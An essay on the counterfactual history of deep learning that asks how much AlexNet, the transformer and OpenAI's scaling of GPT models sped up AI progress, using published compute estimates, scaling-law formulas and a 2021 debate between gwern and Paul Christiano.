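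A 44-fold reduction brings the computation needed to match AlexNet down to about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations. A 3 GHz Pentium 4, the processor in Microsoft's 2005 experiments, could do at most about 12 billion operations a second, so the training would have taken two weeks at full speed and perhaps a month or two in practice. With the methods of 2019, someone with enough labelled pictures could have matched AlexNet on an ordinary computer in 2005. But researchers developed many of those methods after AlexNet, through GPU experiments that would have been far too slow on a Pentium. So although the hardware of 2005 did not rule out a breakthrough, the calculation doesn't show that anyone then had a realistic way to reach one.

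### If the Toronto team had not entered

If Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had neither entered in 2012 nor published a result on ImageNet, and everything else up to then had stayed the same, the Tokyo team would have won with an error rate of 26.2 percent. Progress in the contest would have appeared to stall, and that alone might have encouraged people to try something different.

Schmidhuber's group, LeCun's group and Google were the most likely to have taken AlexNet's place. Schmidhuber's group had fast code and had presented DanNet at the leading vision conference in July 2012. LeCun's group had long experience with convolutional networks. Google had far more computing power than either and had already tested its cat network on ImageNet pictures. LeCun's group won the object-location part of the 2013 contest, and Google won the main part in 2014. Both had seen AlexNet by then, so their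 victories are weak evidence of what they would have done without it.

If each of the three groups had a 25 to 40 percent chance per year of producing a decisive result, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 58 to 78 percent within a year and 82 to 95 percent within two. The yearly chances are guesses, and the calculation treats the groups as independent, although the same doubts about neural networks could have held back all three. My guess is that a neural network would have won in 2013 or 2014. On this estimate, AlexNet came about a year after its parts were available in 2011, so it was slightly overdue, but it was still a year or two ahead of its likely replacement.

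Vision researchers might have taken somewhat longer to change their minds, since a first win by three percentage points would have been easier to dismiss than one by ten. But the technical obstacles were quickly disappearing. In early 2013 Nvidia began selling a gaming card with 6 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a network of AlexNet's size without splitting it across two cards.

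## Would language models have stalled without the transformer?

AlexNet processed a whole picture at once, so a graphics card could work on every part of it at the same time. For most of the 2010s, the standard tool for tracking how a word's meaning depends on distant words was the LSTM, which goes through a text one word after another, so a graphics card could not work on the whole text at once. The transformer removed this restriction in 2017, and nearly all the well-known chatbots since then have used it. Without it, language models might have stopped improving, or researchers might have settled on something else that worked almost as well.

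### How an LSTM reads a text

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, called its state, and updates the list after every word. If xₜ stands for word number t and hₜ for the state after that word, then

hₜ = F(xₜ, hₜ₋₁),

where training sets the weights inside F. Simple recurrent networks forget quickly, because the error signal shrinks on its way back through the words, as it did through the layers of early deep networks. If it shrinks by 10 percent per word, then after 100 words only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 percent, is left. The network then has almost no way to learn that an early word mattered to a much later one.

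An LSTM adds a second list of numbers, the cell, which serves as a longer-lasting memory. At each word the network calculates three sets of numbers between 0 and 1, called gates, from the new word and the previous state. It then makes two updates:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell is kept, the input gate i sets how much new material, g, is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell passes into the state. In "the keys to the old cabinet are missing", an LSTM could use one of the cell's numbers to record that "keys" is plural, and keep f close to 1 for that number until it reaches the verb. With f at 0.99, about 37 percent of the signal remains after 100 words.

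But the gates for each word depend on the state left by the word before. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a computer can look up the numbers for all the words at once, but it has to calculate the states h₁, h₂ and h₃ in order, and backpropagation has to go through them in reverse. A text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 consecutive steps in each direction, no matter how many processing units the chip has. Programmers can keep the chip busier by training on many texts side by side, but *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, points out that memory limits how many long texts can be processed together.

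### What attention added in 2014

The neural translation systems of 2014 typically used two recurrent networks. The first compressed the source sentence into a list of numbers, which was the same length whether the sentence had five words or 50. The second generated the translation from that list.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, let the second network look back at the source instead. Their first network reads the sentence in both directions and keeps a separate list of numbers, hⱼ, for every source word. Before writing word i of the translation, the system does three things:

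1. A small network compares the writer's current state with each hⱼ and produces a score, eᵢⱼ.
2. The system turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ).
3. It calculates the weighted average cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ and uses this to choose the next word.

This mechanism is called attention. Nobody has to mark which English word corresponds to which French one, because backpropagation trains the scoring network along with the rest of the system. When the system translated "European Economic Area", it correctly matched "zone", the first word of the French phrase, with "Area", the last word of the English one.

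Researchers usually grade translations with BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. After training on sentences of up to 50 words, the system scored 26.75 with attention and 17.82 without it. Its scores dropped sharply on longer sentences without attention, but held steady even beyond 50 words with it. The older phrase-based method still scored higher overall, at 33.30 compared with 28.45 for the attention system after longer training, but the attention system was slightly ahead on sentences without rare words. These results were good enough for other groups to copy the method, and attention soon became a normal addition to recurrent networks.

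### What the 2017 paper removed

Vaswani and seven co-authors, most of them at Google, kept the attention and removed the recurrent network. In a transformer, each word produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares each word's query with every word's key to get the weights, then averages the values. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of tables Q, K and V, the whole operation is

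Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V,

where softmax is the conversion of scores into weights from step 2 above, and d is the length of each query. The division by √d keeps the scores from growing with d, since very large scores would leave almost no error signal to learn from. Apart from softmax, this is all matrix multiplication, which suits GPUs well.

Without recurrence, the network has no information about word order, so the designers added a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position. They also ran eight smaller attention operations, called heads, in parallel, because a single average blurs different kinds of information. And they blocked each position in the output from attending to later positions. A transformer can therefore be trained to predict every next word of a 1,000-word text in one parallel pass, although it still generates new text one word at a time.

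Attention has to compare every word with every other, which takes a lot of computation on long texts. For n words, each represented by a list of d numbers, an attention layer takes roughly n²d operations and a recurrent layer roughly nd². With d at 512, as in the original transformer, attention needs about 17 times fewer operations than recurrence for a 30-word sentence, but about ten times as many for a 5,000-word document.

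On English-to-German translation, the basic transformer scored 27.3 after about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ training operations. Google's LSTM system had scored 24.6 after seven times as many. On English-to-French translation, the basic transformer scored lower than the LSTM system, but a larger transformer scored 41.8 to the LSTM system's 39.9 with about a sixth of the computation.

### How close others were

Vaswani and colleagues list several earlier attempts to avoid step-by-step reading. The Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S used convolutions, which process all positions in parallel. But a convolution covers only a few neighbouring words, so information has to pass through many layers to connect words that are far apart. The number of operations needed grows linearly with distance in ConvS2S and logarithmically in ByteNet, but stays constant in a transformer. End-to-end memory networks applied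 attention repeatedly to a stored text instead of reading it in sequence. Researchers had also used self-attention, which relates the words of a text to one another, for summarising and reading comprehension, though nearly always alongside a recurrent network.

These precursors were not all independent. ByteNet came from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, and Łukasz Kaiser worked on both the Extended Neural GPU and the transformer. But ConvS2S and the memory networks came from Facebook. ConvS2S, published a month before the transformer, also used attention and had already beaten Google's LSTM system at translating into German with less than half the computation. If Google's paper had never appeared, the field would still have had a parallelizable alternative to the LSTM in 2017.

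The paper's note on who did what suggests that the last step still depended on the particular people involved. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention. Noam Shazeer contributed the scaled attention scores, the multiple heads and the method of marking positions, and Kaiser and Aidan Gomez rebuilt the code, which greatly improved the results. An equally good idea with weaker engineering might have looked like another system that roughly matched the LSTM.

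The step looks easier in gwern's *You Could've Invented Transformers* (2025), which sketches an imaginary history of the design. It starts by counting which words follow which, then represents words as lists of numbers so that evidence about "king" can also be used for "queen". A small network slides over the text, then convolutions let it take in more text at once, then a layer mixes all positions using fixed weights. Next, the weights depend on the words themselves, but only within a small neighbourhood. In the following step, which gwern calls the trickiest, the model uses queries and keys to calculate each word's own weights for every other word. He thinks a learner might first need a cruder kind of attention that picks out one word at a time.

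Gwern says his reconstruction is a teaching device and not how the discovery happened, which took a great deal of trial and error. Two of his stepping stones, the fixed mixing layer and the convolutions with changing weights, came after the transformer. The real researchers also had an advantage over his imaginary ones, because by 2017 translation systems had been calculating such weights for three years. The trickiest step in the reconstruction was therefore mostly done, but the researchers still had to believe that attention could work without the recurrent network.

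### The argument of 2021

In 2021 gwern argued that language models could have stalled without the transformer. He was debating online with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, about whether a single discovery could make AI progress jump. He said recurrent networks were not "a tweak or two away" from transformers and could not make good use of more computation. Without transformers, OpenAI might have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, seen that it led nowhere, and stopped. Researchers would have gone on using recurrent networks with fewer than 100 million weights, and a growing supply of cheap computation would have gone unused until someone found a better design. He thought this was evident because no recurrent network had appeared that kept improving the way transformers did.

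Christiano agreed that transformers mattered a great deal, but replied that nobody can observe what would have happened without them, and that the outcome would have depended on what other researchers did instead. He also asked what exactly gwern was removing from history, since attention was already popular alongside LSTMs before 2017. Gwern might have meant that attention never caught on, or that everyone used it for translation and nobody thought of applying it within a single text. Christiano found some of these versions too implausible to be of much interest.

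Christiano has the stronger argument on method. The years after 2017 are a poor guide to a world without transformers, because the transformer's success gave people a reason to stop working on the alternatives. The years before 2017 are fairer evidence, and they give gwern some support. Many able researchers had been trying to improve LSTMs, and none had produced anything that made a $10 million training run look sensible. But they had also been moving towards attention and parallel processing throughout that time.

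One rough test is a forecast made around the start of 2020 in an online discussion of GPT-2. A participant gave odds of about 80 percent that within three years people would match the best language models of the day without transformers, for example with convolutions, LSTMs and better training methods. Another replied that people had tried this for years before the transformer and now had less incentive to. By early 2023, a group led by the developer Bo Peng had trained RWKV, a recurrent network with up to 14 billion weights that performed about as well as open transformers of similar size. The forecast was roughly right when measured against GPT-2, but by then the best transformers were far ahead of GPT-2. RWKV's design also borrowed heavily from attention, so it was not just an LSTM with better training.

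### How far behind were LSTMs?

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) is best known for finding that a transformer's error falls predictably as it grows, which gave companies a reason to pay for bigger ones. The paper also measured the gap between transformers and LSTMs by training both on the same web pages, in stretches of 1,024 word fragments. The LSTMs predicted the early fragments of each stretch as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on the later ones. So the LSTMs had difficulty using what they had read some time ago, a problem attention had helped with in translation.

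In *Single Headed Attention RNN*, Merity (2019) added attention to an LSTM language model, doing all the work on one GPU. He wrote the paper as an alternate history in which the transformer's inventors never published. He tested the model on enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of a copy of Wikipedia. The score is the average number of bits needed to encode each character given the model's predictions, so lower is better.

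| Model | Weights | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Merity's LSTM without attention | 51 million | 1.330 |
| Mogrifier LSTM, without attention | 48 million | 1.146 |
| Merity's LSTM with attention in one layer | 52 million | 1.076 |
| Merity's LSTM with attention in all four layers | 54 million | 1.068 |
| Transformer-XL, 12 layers | 41 million | 1.06 |
| Adaptive Transformer | 39 million | 1.02 |
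| Sparse Transformer | 95 million | 0.99 |

A model that scores 1.068 gives the correct next character a typical probability of 48 percent, compared with 50 percent at 0.99. Nearly all of the improvement came from a single layer of attention. Merity did not tune the version without attention separately, so comparing against it overstates the improvement, and the Mogrifier is a fairer comparison. Merity also borrowed from transformer research, including a wide layer like the transformer's. But his result shows that an LSTM with attention could get close to a transformer at this size.

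He also complained about software. Nvidia supplied fast code for ordinary LSTMs but not for the variants he wanted to try, and writing his own usually made training slower. Once most researchers had moved to transformers, the engineering effort followed. This is another case of Hooker's lottery, except that here the success of one method shaped the tools its rivals had to use.

The models in Merity's table are tiny by later standards, and an advantage might grow or shrink with size. Researchers express such advantages as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to 231 published language models, 103 of them transformers, and estimated the transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, with a 95 percent confidence interval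 of 3.3 to 45.7. The range is wide partly because computation and methods improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. The researchers did not control for the length of text each model could use, although they note that longer texts may favour transformers.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran new experiments instead. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text. Each LSTM had a single layer, since two layers did worse at these sizes. After subtracting the error that no model could avoid, they found that the rest followed

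error = A × C^(−α),

where C is the computation used in training. The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much computation, which is about 1,700 times for a transformer and 31,000 times for an LSTM. On these figures, LSTMs would not have hit a wall, but each further improvement would have cost far more.

The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. It was 7.9-fold at one level of error, 29-fold at a lower one, and about 77-fold at 2017 levels of computation. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 352-fold at 2023 levels. They describe their 77-fold figure as slightly larger than earlier estimates and credit Ho and colleagues with a 60-fold one, but Ho and colleagues' own figure is 7.2-fold. Ho and colleagues also cite a 61-fold gain from OpenAI's study of algorithmic efficiency, which compared a 2017 transformer with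 a 2014 translation system.

The larger estimates rest on a long extrapolation. With 40 tokens (word fragments) of training text per weight and about six operations per weight for each token, the largest LSTM would have used about 10¹⁷ operations. Google's larger translation model of 2017 used over 200 times as many. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the result. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25 percent moves the estimate of total algorithmic progress by 2023 from 3,360-fold to as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have helped the LSTMs, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs.

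The experiment favoured the LSTM in some ways. The texts were only 128 fragments long, which limited the harm from its weak long-range memory. But the most important choice, using LSTMs without attention, favoured the transformer. Christiano's point applies here because the likeliest replacement for the transformer in 2017 was a recurrent or convolutional network with attention. The 77-fold advantage over a plain LSTM probably overstates the transformer's advantage over such a network. Nobody seems to have measured how well a 2017-style LSTM with attention scales.

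### Recurrent networks after the transformer

Recurrent networks have since improved a great deal, mainly because designers found a way to train them in parallel. Suppose that the update is simply

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ,

where aₜ and bₜ depend on the input but not on the previous state. Two steps in a row then give

hₜ = aₜaₜ₋₁hₜ₋₂ + (aₜbₜ₋₁ + bₜ),

which has the same form as one step. A computer can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so cover 1,024 steps in ten rounds. An LSTM does not allow this because its gates depend on the previous state.

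Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, uses this kind of update. They reported that a version with about 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size. Sepp Hochreiter, who had invented the LSTM with Schmidhuber, introduced an extended version, the xLSTM, in 2024. Developers have since had more success with hybrids, which use recurrence in most layers to save memory on long texts and keep some attention for looking up details. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, three of every four layers are recurrent in this sense and the other uses full attention. The companies behind the strongest models of 2026 mostly keep their designs secret, but none is known to have dropped attention entirely.

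These models are evidence that architectures other than the transformer could have worked at scale, but weaker evidence that anyone would have built them without it. Their designers knew what performance to aim for, and had the datasets, training recipes and chips that the transformer's success had led people to develop. The most relevant precedent is the quasi-recurrent network, or QRNN, which Merity and colleagues at Salesforce published in 2016. It calculated its gates in parallel and left only a small amount of arithmetic to do in sequence. So at least one group had started to remove the LSTM's bottleneck in a different way before the transformer appeared.

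### Turning the gap into years

The calculation that converted a missing GPU speed-up into years of delay also applies here. If training computation grows r-fold a year, the delay from missing a G-fold gain is ln G / ln r years. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for notable models. At that rate, the delay from missing a 77-fold gain is ln 77 / ln 4.1, or about 3.1 years. The table adds the other estimates and two slower growth rates.

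| Estimate of the transformer's gain | Growth of 4.1-fold a year | 2-fold a year | 2-fold every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 7.2-fold | 1.4 years | 2.8 years | 5.7 years |
| OpenAI's translation comparison, 61-fold | 2.9 years | 5.9 years | 11.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues at 2017 levels, 77-fold | 3.1 years | 6.3 years | 12.5 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues at 2023 levels, 352-fold | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 16.9 years |

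The slower rates matter because computation grew partly as a result of the transformer's success. Companies bought more chips because larger transformers kept performing better. If larger LSTMs had improved as slowly as Gundlach and colleagues' exponents imply, investors would have had less reason to fund the next one. The last column shows the extreme case, in which budgets stay flat and computation grows only as chips improve, doubling every two years under Moore's law. The 3.1-year figure also counts only arithmetic operations. An LSTM that needed as many operations as a transformer would still take longer to train, because it has to do more of them in sequence.

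But the computation used to train models was already growing quickly before 2017. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that training budgets had doubled about every six months since the start of deep learning, or roughly quadrupled each year. Image recognition and game-playing systems drove much of the early growth and would have continued to do so for a while without the transformer. Sustaining that growth would have become harder as budgets rose. A laboratory can easily quadruple a budget of $1,000, but it needs strong evidence to quadruple one of $10 million, a level that language models began to reach around 2020.

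The likely delay also depends on which change to history we imagine, as Christiano said. If only Google's paper had been missing, ConvS2S and the rest of the work on attention would still have existed, and somebody would probably have removed the convolutions within six months to two years. If everyone had stuck with recurrence, LSTMs with attention and faster recurrent models such as the QRNN would have kept improving, and a model as good as GPT-3 might have come two to five years late. A stall as long as the one gwern described would probably have required attention itself to fail in 2014, which is hard to imagine given that it raised a translation score by half.

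## Did the turn to scaling language models depend on a few believers?

The transformer made it practical to train a very large language model, but somebody still had to decide to pay for one. OpenAI's first transformer, in 2018, had about 100 million weights, and GPT-3, two years later, had 175 billion. The idea that text prediction would keep improving with size was older than OpenAI, and Google had already acted on it once. Still, the usual explanation for the growth in model size is that a handful of people at OpenAI, chiefly Alec Radford, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, expected this improvement when almost nobody else did.

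### Google's trillion-word models

In 2005 Franz Och, who had joined Google the year before, gave a talk at a workshop on machine translation. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) reproduces his results slide, which plots the accuracy of Google's system against the amount of text used to train it. Accuracy kept rising as the training text grew to well over a trillion words. The paper also describes an audience shaken to see years of research made irrelevant, but that description relies on the memory of one co-author who was there.

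Google's language model was an n-gram model, not a neural network. An n-gram model counts how often short sequences of words occur. To estimate the chance that "mat" follows "sat on the", it divides the count of "sat on the mat" by the count of "sat on the". If the full sequence never appears in the training text, the model falls back on a shorter one, such as "on the mat". In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained such models on up to 2 trillion tokens, almost seven times as many as were used to train GPT-3 13 years later. They called their fallback rule "Stupid Backoff" because it was crude, but with enough text it worked nearly as well as a much more refined method.

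The returns were steady but increasingly expensive. Each equal step in accuracy needed twice as much text, so

accuracy = a + b × log₂(words of training text).

Each doubling of the text brings a similar gain, so going from a billion words to a trillion yields roughly ten such gains, and the next one requires another trillion words. Saphra and colleagues recount that well-funded groups then looked for quicker gains elsewhere. Academics with modest hardware caught up by 2013, and by 2016 neural networks had taken over, including in Google's own translation service. Google's researchers therefore had equally good evidence that more text helped and that a company could eventually find it not worth paying for.

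### Baidu's curves and OpenAI's reviews

Neural networks raised the question again. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how quickly their errors fell as training data grew. Working at Baidu, they divided each dataset into portions, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the model size that did best on each portion. In every field they tried, the results followed a power law:

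error = α × m^β,

where m is the amount of training data and β is a negative number that sets how steeply the error falls. Ten times as much data multiplies the error by 10^β.

| Task | β | Effect of ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | −0.309 | 51 percent less error |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50 percent less error |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26 percent less error |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 14 percent less error |

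Baidu therefore had scaling curves for language models more than two years before OpenAI published its own. But of the four tasks, next-word prediction seemed to improve least with more data. The measures of error differ between tasks, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but Hestness and colleagues also concluded that language models would need far more data to improve significantly. They found that a better design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. Their language models were all recurrent, so they could not have seen the steeper curve that Gundlach and colleagues later measured for transformers.

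OpenAI's work that year was much smaller. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a variant of the LSTM to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. Training took about a month on four graphics cards and used no labels showing which reviews were positive. They used the model's 4,096 units to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. This method got 91.8 percent right on a standard test, compared with 90.2 percent for a combination of 30 models built for the task. One unit, later known as the sentiment neuron, held nearly all the relevant information. When the researchers fixed that unit at a positive value, the model wrote praise, and at a negative value it mostly wrote complaints.

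This experiment showed that a model could learn something useful just by predicting text, but it was weak evidence for making models bigger. On a much larger set of Yelp reviews, giving the system 10,000 times as many labelled examples raised its accuracy by little more than 1 percent. Radford and colleagues called this a "capacity ceiling" and suggested several causes, including that they had trained the model only on product reviews. Even with all the examples, the system was slightly less accurate than a classifier that counted word sequences.

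### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

In June 2018 OpenAI released GPT-1, which combined next-word prediction with the transformer. The model first learned to predict text from books and then received further training, called fine-tuning, on labelled examples of each task. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google had done much the same with recurrent networks in 2015, as Alec Radford and his colleagues at OpenAI acknowledged. Google's BERT followed four months after GPT-1. It learned by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, which made it good at classifying text but poorly suited to writing it. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) credits BERT's success with starting a "gold rush" of larger models.

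The sizes below are the rounded ones that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, give in presenting GPT-3.

| Model | Date | Developer | Weights | Increase over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | OpenAI | 100 million | |
| BERT | October 2018 | Google | 300 million | 3-fold |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | 5-fold |
| Megatron-LM | September 2019 | Nvidia | 8 billion | 5-fold |
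| T5 | October 2019 | Google | 11 billion | 1.4-fold |
| Turing-NLG | February 2020 | Microsoft | 17 billion | 1.5-fold |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 10-fold |

Three other companies had trained language models larger than GPT-2 before GPT-3 appeared. But Nvidia and Microsoft were building on GPT-2's approach, and the increases in size had become small by early 2020. OpenAI's tenfold increase with GPT-3 was much larger than either of the two before it.

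### What a tenfold increase buys

OpenAI had a formula to justify the jump. A language model's loss, L, measures how badly it predicts text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues reported that, with a well-chosen model size and enough data,

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050,

where C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

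With C = 1, the loss is 2.66, which corresponds to a typical probability of 7.0 percent for the correct token. With C = 10, the loss is 2.37 and the probability 9.4 percent. Every tenfold increase cuts the loss by the same 11 percent, and halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. (Gundlach and colleagues' curve is steeper partly because it leaves out the unavoidable error.)

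Along with the formula, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times the computation to train a model about five times as large on only twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice to the size of GPT-3. Later work found that model and text should instead grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the mistake partly to OpenAI's having fitted its curves to small models, and estimate that correcting it had reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 by 2023. A company without OpenAI's formula could therefore have matched GPT-3 with a smaller model trained on more text.

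GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, training took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 3,600 petaflop/s-days. The formula gives a loss of 1.76 for that amount of computation. Brown and colleagues extended the power law by a factor of a hundred and found at most a slight departure from it.

### Why the bet was uncertain

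The scaling curve could have flattened before GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their equations contradicted each other at very large scales, because the training they recommended used too little new text to produce the improvement they predicted. They calculated that the power law must fail at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. Training GPT-3 took more than a third of that, which was within the margin of error. Nobody had a theory that could show whether the law would hold that far, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear.

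A lower loss also didn't guarantee a more useful model. GPT-3's designers hoped it would do new tasks after seeing a few examples in its input, without fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 had answered only 4 percent of a standard set of factual questions correctly and scored more than 35 points below the best system on a test of questions in conversation. In 2020 Yonatan Bisk and colleagues pointed out that doubling model size, from Nvidia's 8 billion weights to Microsoft's 17 billion, had improved accuracy by only 1.5 percent on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. They argued that adding orders of magnitude more hardware and data was "not the path forward".

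OpenAI did not publish what GPT-3 cost to train, but the number of operations allows a rough estimate. If each of the Nvidia V100 chips OpenAI used sustained 25 trillion operations a second, the final training run took 3.5 million chip-hours. The sentiment neuron had taken about 2,900. At an assumed $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, GPT-3's final run cost about $5 million to $10 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, but they could not afford to train the model again.

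The results justified the spending, though not on every test. GPT-3 got 86.4 percent on LAMBADA, compared with the previous best of 68.0. On the factual questions that GPT-2 had failed, GPT-3 got 29.9 percent, below the 36.6 percent of a fine-tuned T5. Part of the LAMBADA gain came from showing the model several completed examples first. With those examples, even a version with 2.7 billion weights beat Microsoft's 17-billion-weight model. Other companies therefore already had models large enough to produce some of GPT-3's surprising results, but they had not tested them in this way.

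*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports a discussion among researchers soon after GPT-3's release. Participants found it remarkable that the model's abilities came merely from more weights and data, and several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. By then, belief in scaling was no longer limited to the people who had funded the model.

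### What the participants remember

The believers' accounts mostly date from after events had proved them right. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he first noticed the benefits of scale while working on speech recognition at Baidu in 2014. He wondered whether speech was a special case, and after GPT-1 he concluded that it was not. Radford told *Wired* in 2023 that he had made more progress in two weeks with the transformer than in the previous two years. People who were just as confident about some other approach are seldom asked about it, so interviews like these make foresight look rarer and more reliable than it was.

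Documents from the time support part of the story. In 2014 Sutskever, then at Google, claimed on the closing slide of a conference talk that a very big network trained on a big dataset was guaranteed to succeed. Amodei's speech recognition paper from Baidu, published in 2016, reported steady gains from more data. Both men held some version of the belief before GPT-1. But Sutskever announced his to a hall full of researchers, and Amodei formed his at Baidu, where Hestness and colleagues later measured the same effect and cited his paper as a forerunner of their study.

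Researchers who believed in scaling also moved between companies. Sutskever and Rafal Jozefowicz, one of his co-authors on the sentiment neuron, had both come to OpenAI from Google. Two of the Baidu study's co-authors, Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou, later moved to Google and helped to create T5. These moves make the groups less independent than a list of companies suggests, but they also mean that the idea would have survived the loss of any one group. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), which came from outside these companies, related error to both model size and data four months before OpenAI's scaling laws appeared. Few people held the narrower belief that next-word prediction alone, made ten times larger in a single step, would produce a model worth millions of dollars.

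### What stopped Baidu and Google

Baidu was willing to spend on scaling research. Its study used about 50 years of GPU time, roughly an eighth of the chip-hours of GPT-3's final run, although on older chips. Hestness and colleagues report that they ran out of GPU memory most often when training the largest models on the largest datasets, and that their longest runs took six weeks. To split a model across more chips, they would have had to change their software substantially. These were obstacles in 2017, but Nvidia overcame them within two years.

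How Baidu's researchers proposed to use their curves probably mattered more. They recommended using them to find faults in training, decide how much data to collect and plan new chips. They also suggested comparing designs on small datasets, since the better design should stay ahead as the data grew. That was sensible advice for a company improving a speech recogniser, but a small-scale comparison would have understated the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows with computation. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress of this kind, where the benefits grow with scale, has favoured developers with the most computing power. A researcher who never ran a large experiment had little chance of noticing it.

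Google had fewer technical obstacles. It had invented the transformer, designed its own chips and trained T5 with about a tenth of GPT-3's computation. One likely reason it did not scale further is that fine-tuned models already met its needs. BERT improved Google's search results, and T5 set records on benchmarks. A model with 175 billion weights would have cost far too much to run on every search, and in 2019 it would probably have scored worse than a smaller fine-tuned model on the tests researchers cared about. Google's earlier n-gram work may also have made some of its staff wary of gains that each required another doubling in scale. Public documents do not show how much each of these factors mattered.

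Google was also working on text generation. In January 2020 it announced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights, and reported that people rated its conversation more highly as its loss fell. This result gave Google its own reason to train a larger model four months before GPT-3 appeared, though GPT-2 had shown what such models could write a year before Meena.

### When would somebody else have trained it?

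Suppose OpenAI had stopped after GPT-2 and published neither its scaling laws nor GPT-3. Between BERT in October 2018 and Turing-NLG in February 2020, the size of the largest model made outside OpenAI grew 57-fold. At that rate, another company would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion weights in November 2020. That date is probably too early, because the last two increases before GPT-3 were much smaller than the earlier ones.

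Training compute gives a better estimate than model size, since another company could have chosen a different size. Brown and colleagues count 382 petaflop/s-days for T5 and 3,640 for GPT-3, a 9.5-fold difference. If Google's largest runs had grown at the 4.1-fold yearly rate typical of notable models, they would have closed that gap in ln 9.5 / ln 4.1, or 1.6 years. Counting from October 2019, that is the middle of 2021. Someone would then have had to try giving the model examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it, which could have taken another few months. A delay of one to one and a half years seems reasonable.

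Later models show that other companies had the means to train a model of GPT-3's size. Huawei announced one with 200 billion weights in April 2021, and the Israeli company AI21 announced one with 178 billion that August. Both companies had GPT-3 to copy, so the dates are weak evidence of whether either would have taken the risk first.

Removing OpenAI's language work from 2017 onwards changes more. Google would probably still have combined the transformer with pretraining, since it had both ideas, but BERT might have come some months later without GPT-1 to improve on. Without GPT-2 to enlarge, Nvidia and Microsoft might have built bigger versions of BERT instead. Companies could then have spent as much on training and still used their models mainly for classification and search. A general text generator as capable as GPT-3 would plausibly have arrived between 2021 and 2023, one to three years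 late. The earlier date is more likely if Google had followed up Meena quickly, and the later one if it had kept judging language models by their performance after fine-tuning.

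## How much did particular firms and founders change the pace?

If GPT-3 would have come one to three years later without OpenAI's language work, the pace of AI depended partly on OpenAI's existence. Its founders started it in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind, another AI company. DeepMind had found its first big investor through a man who feared that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Some people conclude that those who worried most about AI did the most to speed it up.

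### DeepMind and its early investors

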